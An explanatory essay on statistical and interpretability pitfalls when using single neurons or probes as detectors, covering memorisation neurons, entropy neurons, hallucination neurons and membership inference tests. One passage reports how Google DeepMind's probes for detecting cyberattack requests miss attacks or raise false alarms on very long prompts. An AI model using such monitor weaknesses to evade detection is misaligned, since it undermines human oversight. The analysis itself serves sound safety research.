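Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the geometry with colours. Two neurons have to represent red, green and blue, so the vectors for the three colours point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The vector for a mixture is the sum of the vectors for its component colours.

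| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dark red (1/3 red) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Salmon (full red, 2/3 green, 2/3 blue) | 0.33 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher wants to detect green and has only green and red examples. Neuron 1 is low on green and high on red, so a threshold at 0 separates the two perfectly. But the detector will also flag every blue example, because neuron 1 has the same value for blue as for green. Neuron 2 could be used to distinguish blue from green, but the detector doesn't use it.

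Dark red and salmon are a worse case, since even both neurons together can't distinguish them. This can't happen if every colour is a mixture of at most two of the three. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove more generally that if few enough features are active at once, it is possible to work out which ones they are, even when there are many more features than neurons. But the calculation needs all the neurons, and a single-neuron detector uses only one.

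Something similar happens in real language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word when it is paired with a different one. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they also responded to a large variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant".

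In one study, three neurons in the same layer responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the three shared few of these, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" from all the other text almost perfectly. The model can therefore represent a phrase quite precisely even if no single neuron does. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such combinations automatically.

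A neuron with many false positives may represent something broader than the target concept rather than being in superposition. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect passive verbs in Pythia 6.9B, they found one in layer 8 with high recall and low precision. It responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and to some past participles, such as "written" in "a book written by a friend". A search for verbs in general found a neuron in layer 9 with high precision and low recall. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs or several other kinds, so neither neuron matched a standard grammatical category.

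Reading the false positives can help tell these cases apart. If they resemble the target concept, the neuron probably represents something broader, and if they seem unrelated to it and to each other, superposition is more likely. By this test, the disclaimers and calls to action that Slonski's neurons wrongly flagged suggest a broader feature.

Slonski's neurons are in layer 10 of 16, which also makes superposition a less likely explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues found signs of much more superposition in the first quarter of a model's layers than in the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to be dedicated to a property of a whole passage, such as being in French. Being memorised is also a property of a passage, so it might have a dedicated neuron too. But the French neuron also responded to French names in text in other languages, and the researchers stress how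 hard it is to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. A neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a random sample of text.

### Neurons that adjust the prediction

Some neurons are related to the model's confidence because they help set it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies two kinds, both in the last layer. One kind, entropy neurons, changes the entropy of the predicted probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) but has little effect on which token is most likely.

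They do this through LayerNorm, a rescaling step after the last layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector and divides the result by its standard deviation, so large and small vectors come out at the same scale. The unembedding matrix then converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

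An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The addition barely affects the logits directly, but it makes the residual stream vector longer. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the part of the residual stream vector that determines the logits.

For example, suppose this useful part has length 3 and produces logits of 5, 2.5 and 0 for three candidate words. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after LayerNorm the useful part is three fifths of its previous size, and the logits are 3, 1.5 and 0. The top word's probability falls from 92% to 79%, but the order of the words stays the same.

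Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing neurons at their average activation and measuring how much the loss changed, both with LayerNorm's divisor free to change and with it held constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) further supports the explanation, reporting that the entropy neurons were inactive in GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

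Entropy neurons could easily mislead someone looking for a memorisation detector. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. The model was much more confident the second time, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The one with the largest effect, neuron 2378 in layer 11, became more active. When the researchers stopped it from rising above its average for the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70%. So the neuron was making the model less confident, even though it was most active where the model was most confident. It seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when a confident prediction is right and preventing a very large loss when the prediction is wrong.

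Memorised text seems likely to have the same effect, though these experiments didn't test it. If it does, this neuron would separate memorised from unmemorised passages, but it would also flag repeated text. It may even respond to repetition more directly than to confidence, since its activation fell most of the way back when the researchers disabled three attention heads that detect repetition.

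The neurons that Slonski used are in layer 10, so they aren't entropy neurons of this kind. But Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia 1B, the model Slonski studied, and a search through every layer would include them. Excluding them would not remove the influence of confidence, because other parts of a model also affect confidence. The 2025 study *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which is known to change their confidence. It found that the entropy neurons stayed largely the same, so they can't explain the change.

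The other kind, token-frequency neurons, moves predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. When a model has little information about the next word, it is sensible to guess that common words are more likely, and Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's predictions are closer to the word frequencies in its training data when it is less confident. A token-frequency neuron changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Adding c · log f to the logit of a token with frequency f multiplies the token's probability by f^c, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If c = 0.1, the probability of a word relative to one that is 1,000 times rarer roughly doubles, since 1,000^0.1 is about 2. If c = −0.1, it roughly halves.

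Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M moves predictions closer to the overall word frequencies by making common words less likely. This works because the model otherwise predicts common words more often than they occur. A researcher who knew only that the neuron makes rare words more likely might conclude that it moves predictions away from the overall frequencies.

Coordinates of the residual stream can carry word frequency as well. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied last-layer coordinates whose values are extreme on most inputs. Pythia 12B has 36 of them, out of 5,120. When they set these to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and it predicted a wider variety of words. Zeroing 36 random coordinates instead made almost no difference. When they kept only the 36 extreme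 coordinates, the model predicted "the" for about 30% of the inputs. They found a similar pattern in five of the eight models they tested.

Coordinate 1668 in Pythia 1B also has unusually large values, so it might carry word frequency too. However, it stands out from layer 4 onward, while most of the coordinates in Macocco and colleagues' study stand out only near the end of the model, so it may be a different phenomenon. Either way, if memorised and unmemorised passages differ in how common their words are, a neuron or coordinate that carries frequency could separate them even if it had no connection to memorisation.

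### Different words, different thresholds

A neuron can respond to both memorisation and particular words. Slonski found that neuron 5422 in layer 11 separates memorised from unmemorised tokens, but that its activations on the word "the" form a separate cluster. Within this cluster, memorised and unmemorised occurrences are also separate. Other neurons have similar clusters for "an", "to", "for" and other common words.

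This is probably because the residual stream is a sum, and one of its terms is a vector for the current token. The neuron's input weights multiply the whole sum, so each token adds its own amount to the result, whatever the context. If that amount is unusually large or small for "the", all the values for "the" shift together.

A single threshold then can't be right for every word. Suppose higher scores indicate memorisation. As an invented example, take a test set of 1,000 memorised and 1,000 unmemorised tokens, with "the" occurring 60 times in each group.

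| Tokens | Score if memorised | Score if unmemorised |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | −0.5 | −3 |
| All other words | 4 | 0 |

With a threshold of 2, the detector misses all 60 memorised occurrences of "the" but classifies all other words correctly. Lowering the threshold to −1 catches those 60 but wrongly flags 940 unmemorised tokens. No single threshold classifies everything correctly, but using −1 for "the" and 2 for all other words would. This fits Slonski's suggestion that the model uses such activations as relative rather than absolute values.

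With the threshold at 2, overall accuracy is still 97%, so the problem is easy to miss. It would matter more with a rule like the one Slonski used to label SlimPajama, which required at least ten tokens in a row to be in the memorised range. If 6% of tokens are "the" and they are spread at random, only about 54% of ten-token stretches contain none (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). The rule would reject the other 46% if the neuron had the scores in the table, even in text that the model has memorised completely. The remaining stretches would include too many lists, headings and other text that rarely uses "the", and a probe trained on them could learn to recognise those kinds of text. Slonski used a different neuron for the labelling, number 1857, so this would apply only if that neuron has similar clusters.

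### When the strongest examples mislead

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running a large collection of text through the model, sorting it by the neuron's activation and reading the top 10 or 20 examples. If the examples have something in common, researchers name the neuron after it. This can make a neuron seem to have a single meaning when it has several.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words. The examples that activated its neuron 221 most strongly suggested that it responds to song titles in one dataset, to events with dates in another, and to something else in a third. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the pattern they found. The researchers found an average of about 2.5 patterns per neuron.

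"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two reasons why a neuron can seem to encode a single concept when it doesn't. One is that any dataset covers only a narrow slice of the sentences possible in English. The other is that BERT places similar sentences close together in its vector space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The paper found the same effect with random directions in place of neurons. A clear theme among a neuron's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role.

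The neurons in this study were coordinates of the residual stream, where Gurnee and colleagues would expect mixed meanings even without superposition. But they found a similar problem in MLP neurons. The neuron that responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven" also responded to many other phrases. Yet when they searched 10 billion tokens for the examples that activated it most strongly, 16 of the top 20 were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those examples would have thought the neuron detected one fragment of German.

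Summary statistics can also hide what else a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.95. But titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it, and the rest were section headings. The score was high because the negative examples were random tokens, very few of which come from section headings.

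What a neuron responds to near the threshold matters more for a detector than what it responds to at the top of its range. Suppose a detector for memorised text flags any passage on which the neuron's activation exceeds 2.5. The 20 strongest examples might all be memorised Bible verses, with activations as high as 12, but the detector would also flag thousands of cookie notices that score 3 and that the model has not memorised.

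## Choosing the neuron and its threshold

Before setting a threshold, a researcher has to choose a neuron. Pythia 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, with 8,192 in each of its 16 layers. If someone tossed 131,072 coins ten times each, about 128 of them would come up heads every time by chance. Similarly, a search for the neuron with the highest Cohen's d will always find one, and its score will be partly luck.

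### How well the best neuron does by luck

Suppose that none of the 131,072 neurons in Pythia 1B has anything to do with memorisation, and a researcher compares 100 memorised texts with 100 unmemorised ones, using one activation per text. Each neuron's Cohen's d will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √(2/100), or 0.14, so most neurons will score between −0.3 and 0.3. But the most extreme of 131,072 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero. The best neuron will therefore have an absolute d of about 4.6 × 0.14, or 0.65, which many researchers would call a medium-sized effect.

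This figure depends heavily on what counts as one observation. Slonski had 5,000 tokens in each group. If the tokens were independent, the standard deviation of d would be 0.02, and the best neuron would reach about 0.09 by chance. But each group's tokens came from about 100 passages, and tokens from the same passage tend to have similar activations. If differences between passages account for a fifth of a neuron's variance, 5,000 tokens carry about as much information as 460 independent ones, and the best neuron would reach about 0.30 by chance. A researcher who used 0.09 as the chance level would mistake many chance results for real effects.

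The calculation also assumes that the neurons are independent and that d is roughly normally distributed. Real neurons are often correlated, which leaves fewer separate chances of a lucky result and lowers the figure. The normal approximation can be poor for neurons that are near zero on most texts and very high on a few.

Slonski's cut-off of 1 is well above 0.65, and the best neuron scored far higher. If the activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 99% accuracy requires a d of about 4.7, whereas a d of 0.65 gives only 63%. So the main worry about Slonski's neurons, more than luck, is that they may respond to confidence or stock phrasing. Adding more passages of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

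The same cut-off would be unsafe in a smaller study. With 42 texts in each group, the best of 131,072 neurons would reach a d of about 1 by chance, and with 20 in each group, about 1.5.

### Repeating the search with shuffled labels

A permutation test measures the chance level directly, without assuming that neurons are independent or normally distributed. To test a memorisation neuron, a researcher would:

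1. Set aside some of the documents, with all their tokens, and leave them out of the search.
2. Search the remaining documents and record the winning neuron's score.
3. Shuffle the labels between documents, so that tokens from the same document stay together. If the documents come in matched pairs, as Slonski's did, swap the labels at random within each pair.
4. Repeat the whole search with the shuffled labels, including every layer, every neuron and any choice between statistics, and record the new winner's score.
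5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compare the real winner with the shuffled winners.
6. Fix the neuron and its threshold, and test them on the documents from step 1.

The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and k is the number of shuffled winners that did at least as well as the real one. If 4 of 999 shuffled winners did at least as well, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. With only 20 shuffles, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048.

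Shuffling the labels but recalculating the score only for the selected neuron overstates the significance of the result, because that neuron was chosen for having the highest score of many, while the shuffled scores show only what one fixed neuron would get by chance. In the example with 100 texts in each group, 95% of the shuffled scores for one fixed neuron would be between −0.28 and 0.28, so a selected neuron that reached a d of 0.65 by chance would look highly significant.

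*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) repeated the full selection in this way when testing whether activations in Bielik, a family of Polish language models, could separate 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones. The 95th percentile of the best AUROC from the shuffled searches was 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model and the type of detector. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore have been weak evidence, even though chance for a detector chosen in advance is 0.5. The real scores were 0.95 or higher. A single shuffle gave only 0.62 to 0.64, so relying on one would have understated how high a search can score by chance.

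Brzezinka searched over layers and a few summary measures, not single neurons. The best of 131,072 independent neurons, tested on the same number of texts, would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.78 by chance.

The last step is needed because the top-ranked neuron's score is usually too high, even when the neuron does detect the concept. It tends to rank first because it was both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new documents.

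None of these steps removes confounds. If all the memorised texts are speeches, shuffling the labels breaks their link to speeches as well as to memorisation. A neuron that responds to speeches would beat the best neuron from every shuffle. It would also pass the last step if the documents set aside came from the same sources.

### Lists of neurons and untrained networks

When researchers want a list of neurons rather than just one, they often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false finds on the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for SAE features with a method called knockoffs.

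For every real feature, the method generates a fake one, its knockoff. The fake has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the method creates it without using the labels. A classifier then trains on the real and fake features together. Each feature's score, W, is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so a W of −0.2 is as likely as a W of 0.2. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W at or above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

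(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t)

is no higher than the target rate.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M to find which were related to sentiment in film reviews. With a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or below, and we would expect no more than about 13 of the 129 to be false finds. That expectation is only approximate, because the knockoffs came from a normal distribution, while many SAE features are exactly zero on most texts.

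Some of the other 75% of the features may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that none do. The method limits false positives among the features it selects, but it doesn't limit how many relevant features it misses. It also rejects any feature that adds nothing to what the others already provide, so two near-copies of a good sentiment feature could both be rejected.

Shuffled labels and knockoffs guard against chance results. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights, tests whether the result depends on what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the analysis didn't correct for the number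 of places tested.

In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using the activations in each layer of BERT. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Every layer of the trained model gave much better results than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The random copies had learned nothing about sentiment, but their activations still depended on the words in each sentence, which a classifier could use to predict sentiment. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies.

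The same control would be easy to run for a memorisation neuron. An untrained copy of Pythia 1B has memorised nothing, so any of its neurons that separates the two groups of passages must be responding to differences in the text. But the control can't reveal a neuron that detects confidence, because an untrained model has no well-founded confidence to detect.

### The hallucination neurons

The problem of unstable finds is clearest in recent work on hallucination. Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* (December 2025) that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict whether its answer to a question was a hallucination. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the MLP block's output on the words of the answer.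 They then trained a linear classifier on these measurements with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

To test them, Gao and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These are the accuracies for Gemma 3 4B, where H-neurons made up about 0.01% of the total:

| Questions | H-neurons | Random neurons |
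|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 70.7% | 59.7% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Things that don't exist | 71.9% | 56.9% |

The results were similar for most of the six models, although for Llama 3.1 8B the H-neurons did worse than random neurons on questions about things that don't exist (43.1% against 50.6%). The classifier was trained only on trivia, so its success on biomedical questions is good evidence that it detects something fairly general. But the random neurons also often scored well above 50%, which suggests that information about hallucination is spread widely through the model.

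*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with a slightly different procedure. Detection still worked. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier with nine neurons had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, and one with eight had 0.97 on biomedical questions. Detection was weaker on web questions, with an AUROC of 0.63.

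They checked whether the selected neurons were special. For each one, they looked for an unselected neuron whose correlation with it was above 0.7 or below -0.7. They also repeated the selection on resampled versions of the training data and measured the overlap between each two selections, which is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. Finally, they compared the selection with the top neurons from a classifier with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons instead of choosing between them. The trivia row comes from a second run that selected ten neurons.

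| Questions | Neurons selected | With a highly correlated alternative | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedicine | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute that the method did not select. This check also picks the highest of roughly 348,000 correlations, but one above 0.7 would rarely occur by chance unless the training set had only about 30 answers. The researchers started from 2,000 questions per dataset.

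The L1 penalty explains much of the instability. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier needs only one of them, and small changes in the data can change which one it uses. An overlap of 0.47 means two selections of ten neurons share between six and seven. This is far more than random selections would share, but too few to treat the list as a fixed set of hallucination neurons.

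No neuron was selected for all three datasets. Trivia and biomedicine shared four neurons, trivia and web searches shared one, and biomedicine and web searches shared none. Yet a classifier trained on web questions had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical ones. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method finds a real signal but not a unique set of neurons that carries it, and the evidence supports this. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 did recur across two datasets and both models, which makes it a good candidate for further tests.

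Other searches give more stable results. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for coordinates of BERT's residual stream that separate AI-written from human text. Their selections, of roughly 60 to 85 coordinates out of 9,216, had an average overlap of 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 for random sets. But this was an easier test than the one Cavus and colleagues used, because Blicharz and Grunwald chose the strength of the penalty and the number of texts to make the overlap high, and any two of their training sets shared most of their texts.

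If the goal is only to detect something, it may not matter which of several similar neurons is chosen. Slonski had several suitable candidates before choosing neuron 1857. But neurons that respond similarly to the texts used to choose them may respond differently to other texts. It would be worth running the other candidates on new text and reading the passages where they differ from the chosen neuron, since those passages are likely to show what else each neuron responds to.

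### Good neurons or a good classifier?

Gao and colleagues used the same type of classifier for the H-neurons and the random neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) shows why this is important. Researchers often rank neurons by how useful they seem for a task and train a classifier on the top few. The classifier's accuracy depends on both the ranking and how good the classifier is, but researchers often treat it as a measure of the ranking alone.

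Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the ranking from the effect of the classifier by testing different combinations of the two. They ranked the 768 coordinates of a layer's residual stream in a multilingual version of BERT by how well they indicated properties such as a word's tense or number. They used three ranking methods, reversed each ranking to get a deliberately bad one, and added a random ranking. They then tested all seven rankings with two kinds of classifier, for 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

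In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as expected, whichever classifier used them. In the rest, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. Someone who tested each method only with its own classifier could easily have concluded that the worse ranking was the better one. Memorising which words had which labels probably helped the more accurate classifier in some cases, since it was also better at learning labels that the researchers had assigned to words at random.

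A threshold on one neuron can memorise very little, so this problem mostly affects larger sets of neurons. It would arise, for example, if someone compared Slonski's neuron with a probe and took the probe's higher accuracy as proof that the probe had found better neurons.

The simplest of the three rankings, which used only the difference between group means, is close to Slonski's ranking by Cohen's d. It was also the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 coordinates, compared with about 13 for random selections.

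### When the target is rare

Slonski's 99% accuracy came from a set where half of the tokens were memorised. In ordinary text, that share could be far lower, which would reduce precision. This table shows the effect in 100,000 tokens for a detector that flags 99% of memorised tokens (its sensitivity, or recall) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| Share memorised | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
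|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |

A higher threshold would improve precision but lower recall. If the two groups' activations follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until precision reaches 90% in the last row would lower recall from 99% to about 82%. To reach that precision, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unmemorised token in 11,000. Slonski's 5,000 unmemorised tokens are too few to check a rate that low, even if they were independent. As a rule of thumb, seeing no errors in n independent examples rules out only error rates above about 3/n, so the check would need about 33,000 independent unmemorised tokens with no false flags.

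Requiring ten flagged tokens in a row, as Slonski did when labelling SlimPajama, would remove almost all false flags if they occurred independently, but they tend to come in runs. A neuron that responds to the first few words of a disclaimer will probably respond to the rest.

AUROC and accuracy can be high even when precision is poor. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 tokens are memorised, and that a neuron's activation is 1 on all of these and on 100 unmemorised tokens of stock phrasing, and 0 everywhere else. Its AUROC is 0.9995 and its accuracy is 99.9%, but its precision is 0.5 because half of the tokens it flags are unmemorised. Its F1 score of 0.67 would also reveal the problem.

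In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores for weaknesses of this kind. The scores measure how well a description such as "dogs" fits a neuron, which is closely related to how well the neuron detects dogs. In one test, they took a concept that fitted a neuron and randomly removed half of its positive labels. The neuron now responded to twice as many things as the labels covered, so a useful score should have dropped. In the opposite test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding false ones.

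These are the shares of real neurons, from vision and language models, for which each score dropped noticeably when half of the labels were missing:

| Score | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% |
| AUROC, with the activation as the score | 53% |
| Difference between group means | 60% |
| F1 | 94% |
| Correlation | 99% |

The poor scores failed mainly on rare concepts, because when few inputs contain the concept, moving half of them to the much larger negative group hardly changes that group. F1, correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve (which summarises precision at every level of recall) passed both tests.

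Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names of some of these scores because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activation. Their "recall" is the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept, which is precision for a detector. Researchers estimate this score informally when they read a neuron's strongest examples, but it doesn't measure how often the neuron misses the concept.

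### When the threshold stops working

A detector can still rank texts well when its threshold no longer works. When Cavus and colleagues applied the classifier trained on web questions to biomedical questions, its AUROC was 0.81, but its balanced accuracy was only 54%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hallucinated answers and the share of correct answers that the classifier labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Hallucinated answers still tended to score higher than correct ones, but most of the scores must have fallen on the same side of the threshold.

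Changes to the model can have the same effect. Gao and colleagues applied classifiers trained on chat models to the corresponding base models. They reported AUROC instead of relying on a fixed threshold, which they considered unreliable since chat training often changes the size of activations. Someone who uses a neuron as a detector can't avoid setting a threshold, because they need one to decide whether the concept is present.

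The length of the text also matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack. They then tested the probes on short prompts and on very long ones, made by combining requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

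| How the probe combines token scores | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 99% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10% | 88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, after training with attention | 8% | 0% | 1.9% | 44% |
| Highest weighted average of any ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

These probes use whole activation vectors, but the same thing would happen to a single neuron. Suppose each token of a 500-token request scores 4 and all other tokens score 0. The mean score is 2 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 0.002 in a prompt of 900,000, so any threshold suited to short prompts will miss the request in the long one.

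Taking the maximum avoids this but gives harmless tokens more chances to cross the threshold. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time.

Averaging over ten tokens at a time worked better because a short request could still stand out, while a single odd token had less influence. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much.

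## Checking for topic, source and date

As Slonski noted, a detector that separates memorised passages from random web text may be detecting the kind of text rather than memorisation. It could also be responding to the source or the date.

A neuron that responds only to genre can appear to detect memorisation. Suppose its activation is 1 on licences, scripture and old speeches and 0 on everything else. If these genres make up 80% of the memorised passages in a test set and 10% of the unmemorised ones, the neuron's AUROC is 0.85. If both groups have the same mix of genres, the AUROC drops to 0.5. Slonski's balanced test set follows this idea, but balancing the obvious genres can leave subtler differences.

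The best evidence of how often this goes wrong comes from membership inference, working out whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers call the methods "attacks" because they could expose private data. The simplest attack labels a text as a member if the model's loss on it is low. Another, Zlib, first divides the loss by the text's compressed size, so that simple text isn't labelled a member just because it is easy to predict.

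### Classifiers that never saw the model

To test a membership inference attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Companies rarely publish their training data, so many researchers used dates to separate the two. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates probably saw the first group and can't have seen the second, but the two groups also describe different events.

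Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much the texts alone give away. Most of their classifiers used a bag of words, which records the words in a text but ignores their order. They trained each one on 80% of a test set's labelled texts and tested it on the other 20%, without ever running a language model. These are the AUROCs for four test sets, two of them made from papers on the arXiv repository:

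| Members | Non-members | Best published attack | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books that GPT-3 has memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia pages from before March 2020 | Pages from after August 2023 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | 0.678 | 0.723 |

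On WikiMIA, the best attack found 43.2% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. At the same false-positive rate, the bag of words found 94.7%, and checking only whether the latest date mentioned in a text was before 2023 found 52.3%.

The clues were often trivial. For the last row of the table, the classifier used only the years in a paper's citations. In another test, the members were papers from February 2023 and the non-members were from March. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", from a template for a conference with a March deadline. Words such as "MMoE" and "speaker-dependent" were signs that a paper was from February.

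In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested a bag-of-words classifier on six datasets that more than ten papers had used. The classifier often had a higher AUROC than the membership inference attacks.

These results don't prove that the attacks relied on dates. The text-only classifiers also had an advantage, because they learned from labelled examples and most attacks do not. But if a classifier can reach an AUROC of 0.80 from the texts alone, an attack's score of 0.80 is no evidence that it detects membership. A search for a memorisation neuron also uses labels, so it can find the same shortcuts as a text-only classifier.

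The attacks mostly failed on better-matched data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on Pythia models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, taking members from the training part of the Pile and non-members from its test part. No AUROC was above 0.6 except on GitHub code, where the highest was 0.717. Across the whole Pile, the best attack on the largest model reached 0.558.

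Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model sees most of its training text only about once, which leaves little trace. The line between members and non-members is also blurry, because they share so much text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the GitHub non-members.

### Membership inference in 2026

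Cleaning data after randomly splitting it into training and test sets can make the split unfair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* how removing duplicates can do this. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. Deduplication removes one if both are in the training set, but keeps both if they are in the test set and researchers compare test documents only with training documents. The test set then contains more repeated text than the training set. Wang and colleagues report that a bag-of-words classifier separated training from test documents with an AUROC of up to 0.86 on some such splits.

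One study avoids the problem by using the order in which a model reads its training data. It took copies of Pythia models saved at step 97,000 of 143,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, and counted texts from before that step as members and texts from after it as non-members. Since the order was random, the two groups should differ only by chance. Text-only classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. The six attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none did significantly better than chance on any model. An attack that uses much more computation, training many extra models for comparison, has worked elsewhere, so membership can leave some trace that these six attacks miss.

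In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result with OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. Where the developers had filtered documents by a quality score, the researchers took members from just above the cut-off and non-members from just below it. They then searched for a set of members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where available, dates. Text-only classifiers scored between 0.48 and 0.52, while the best attacks averaged 0.68.

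Much of the attacks' success came from school maths problems. The more effective attacks averaged 0.88 on these problems, which came from a dataset called GSM8K, but only 0.62 on ordinary web pages and 0.50 on one set of chat data. Membership can therefore be easy to detect for some text even when the wording provides no clue.

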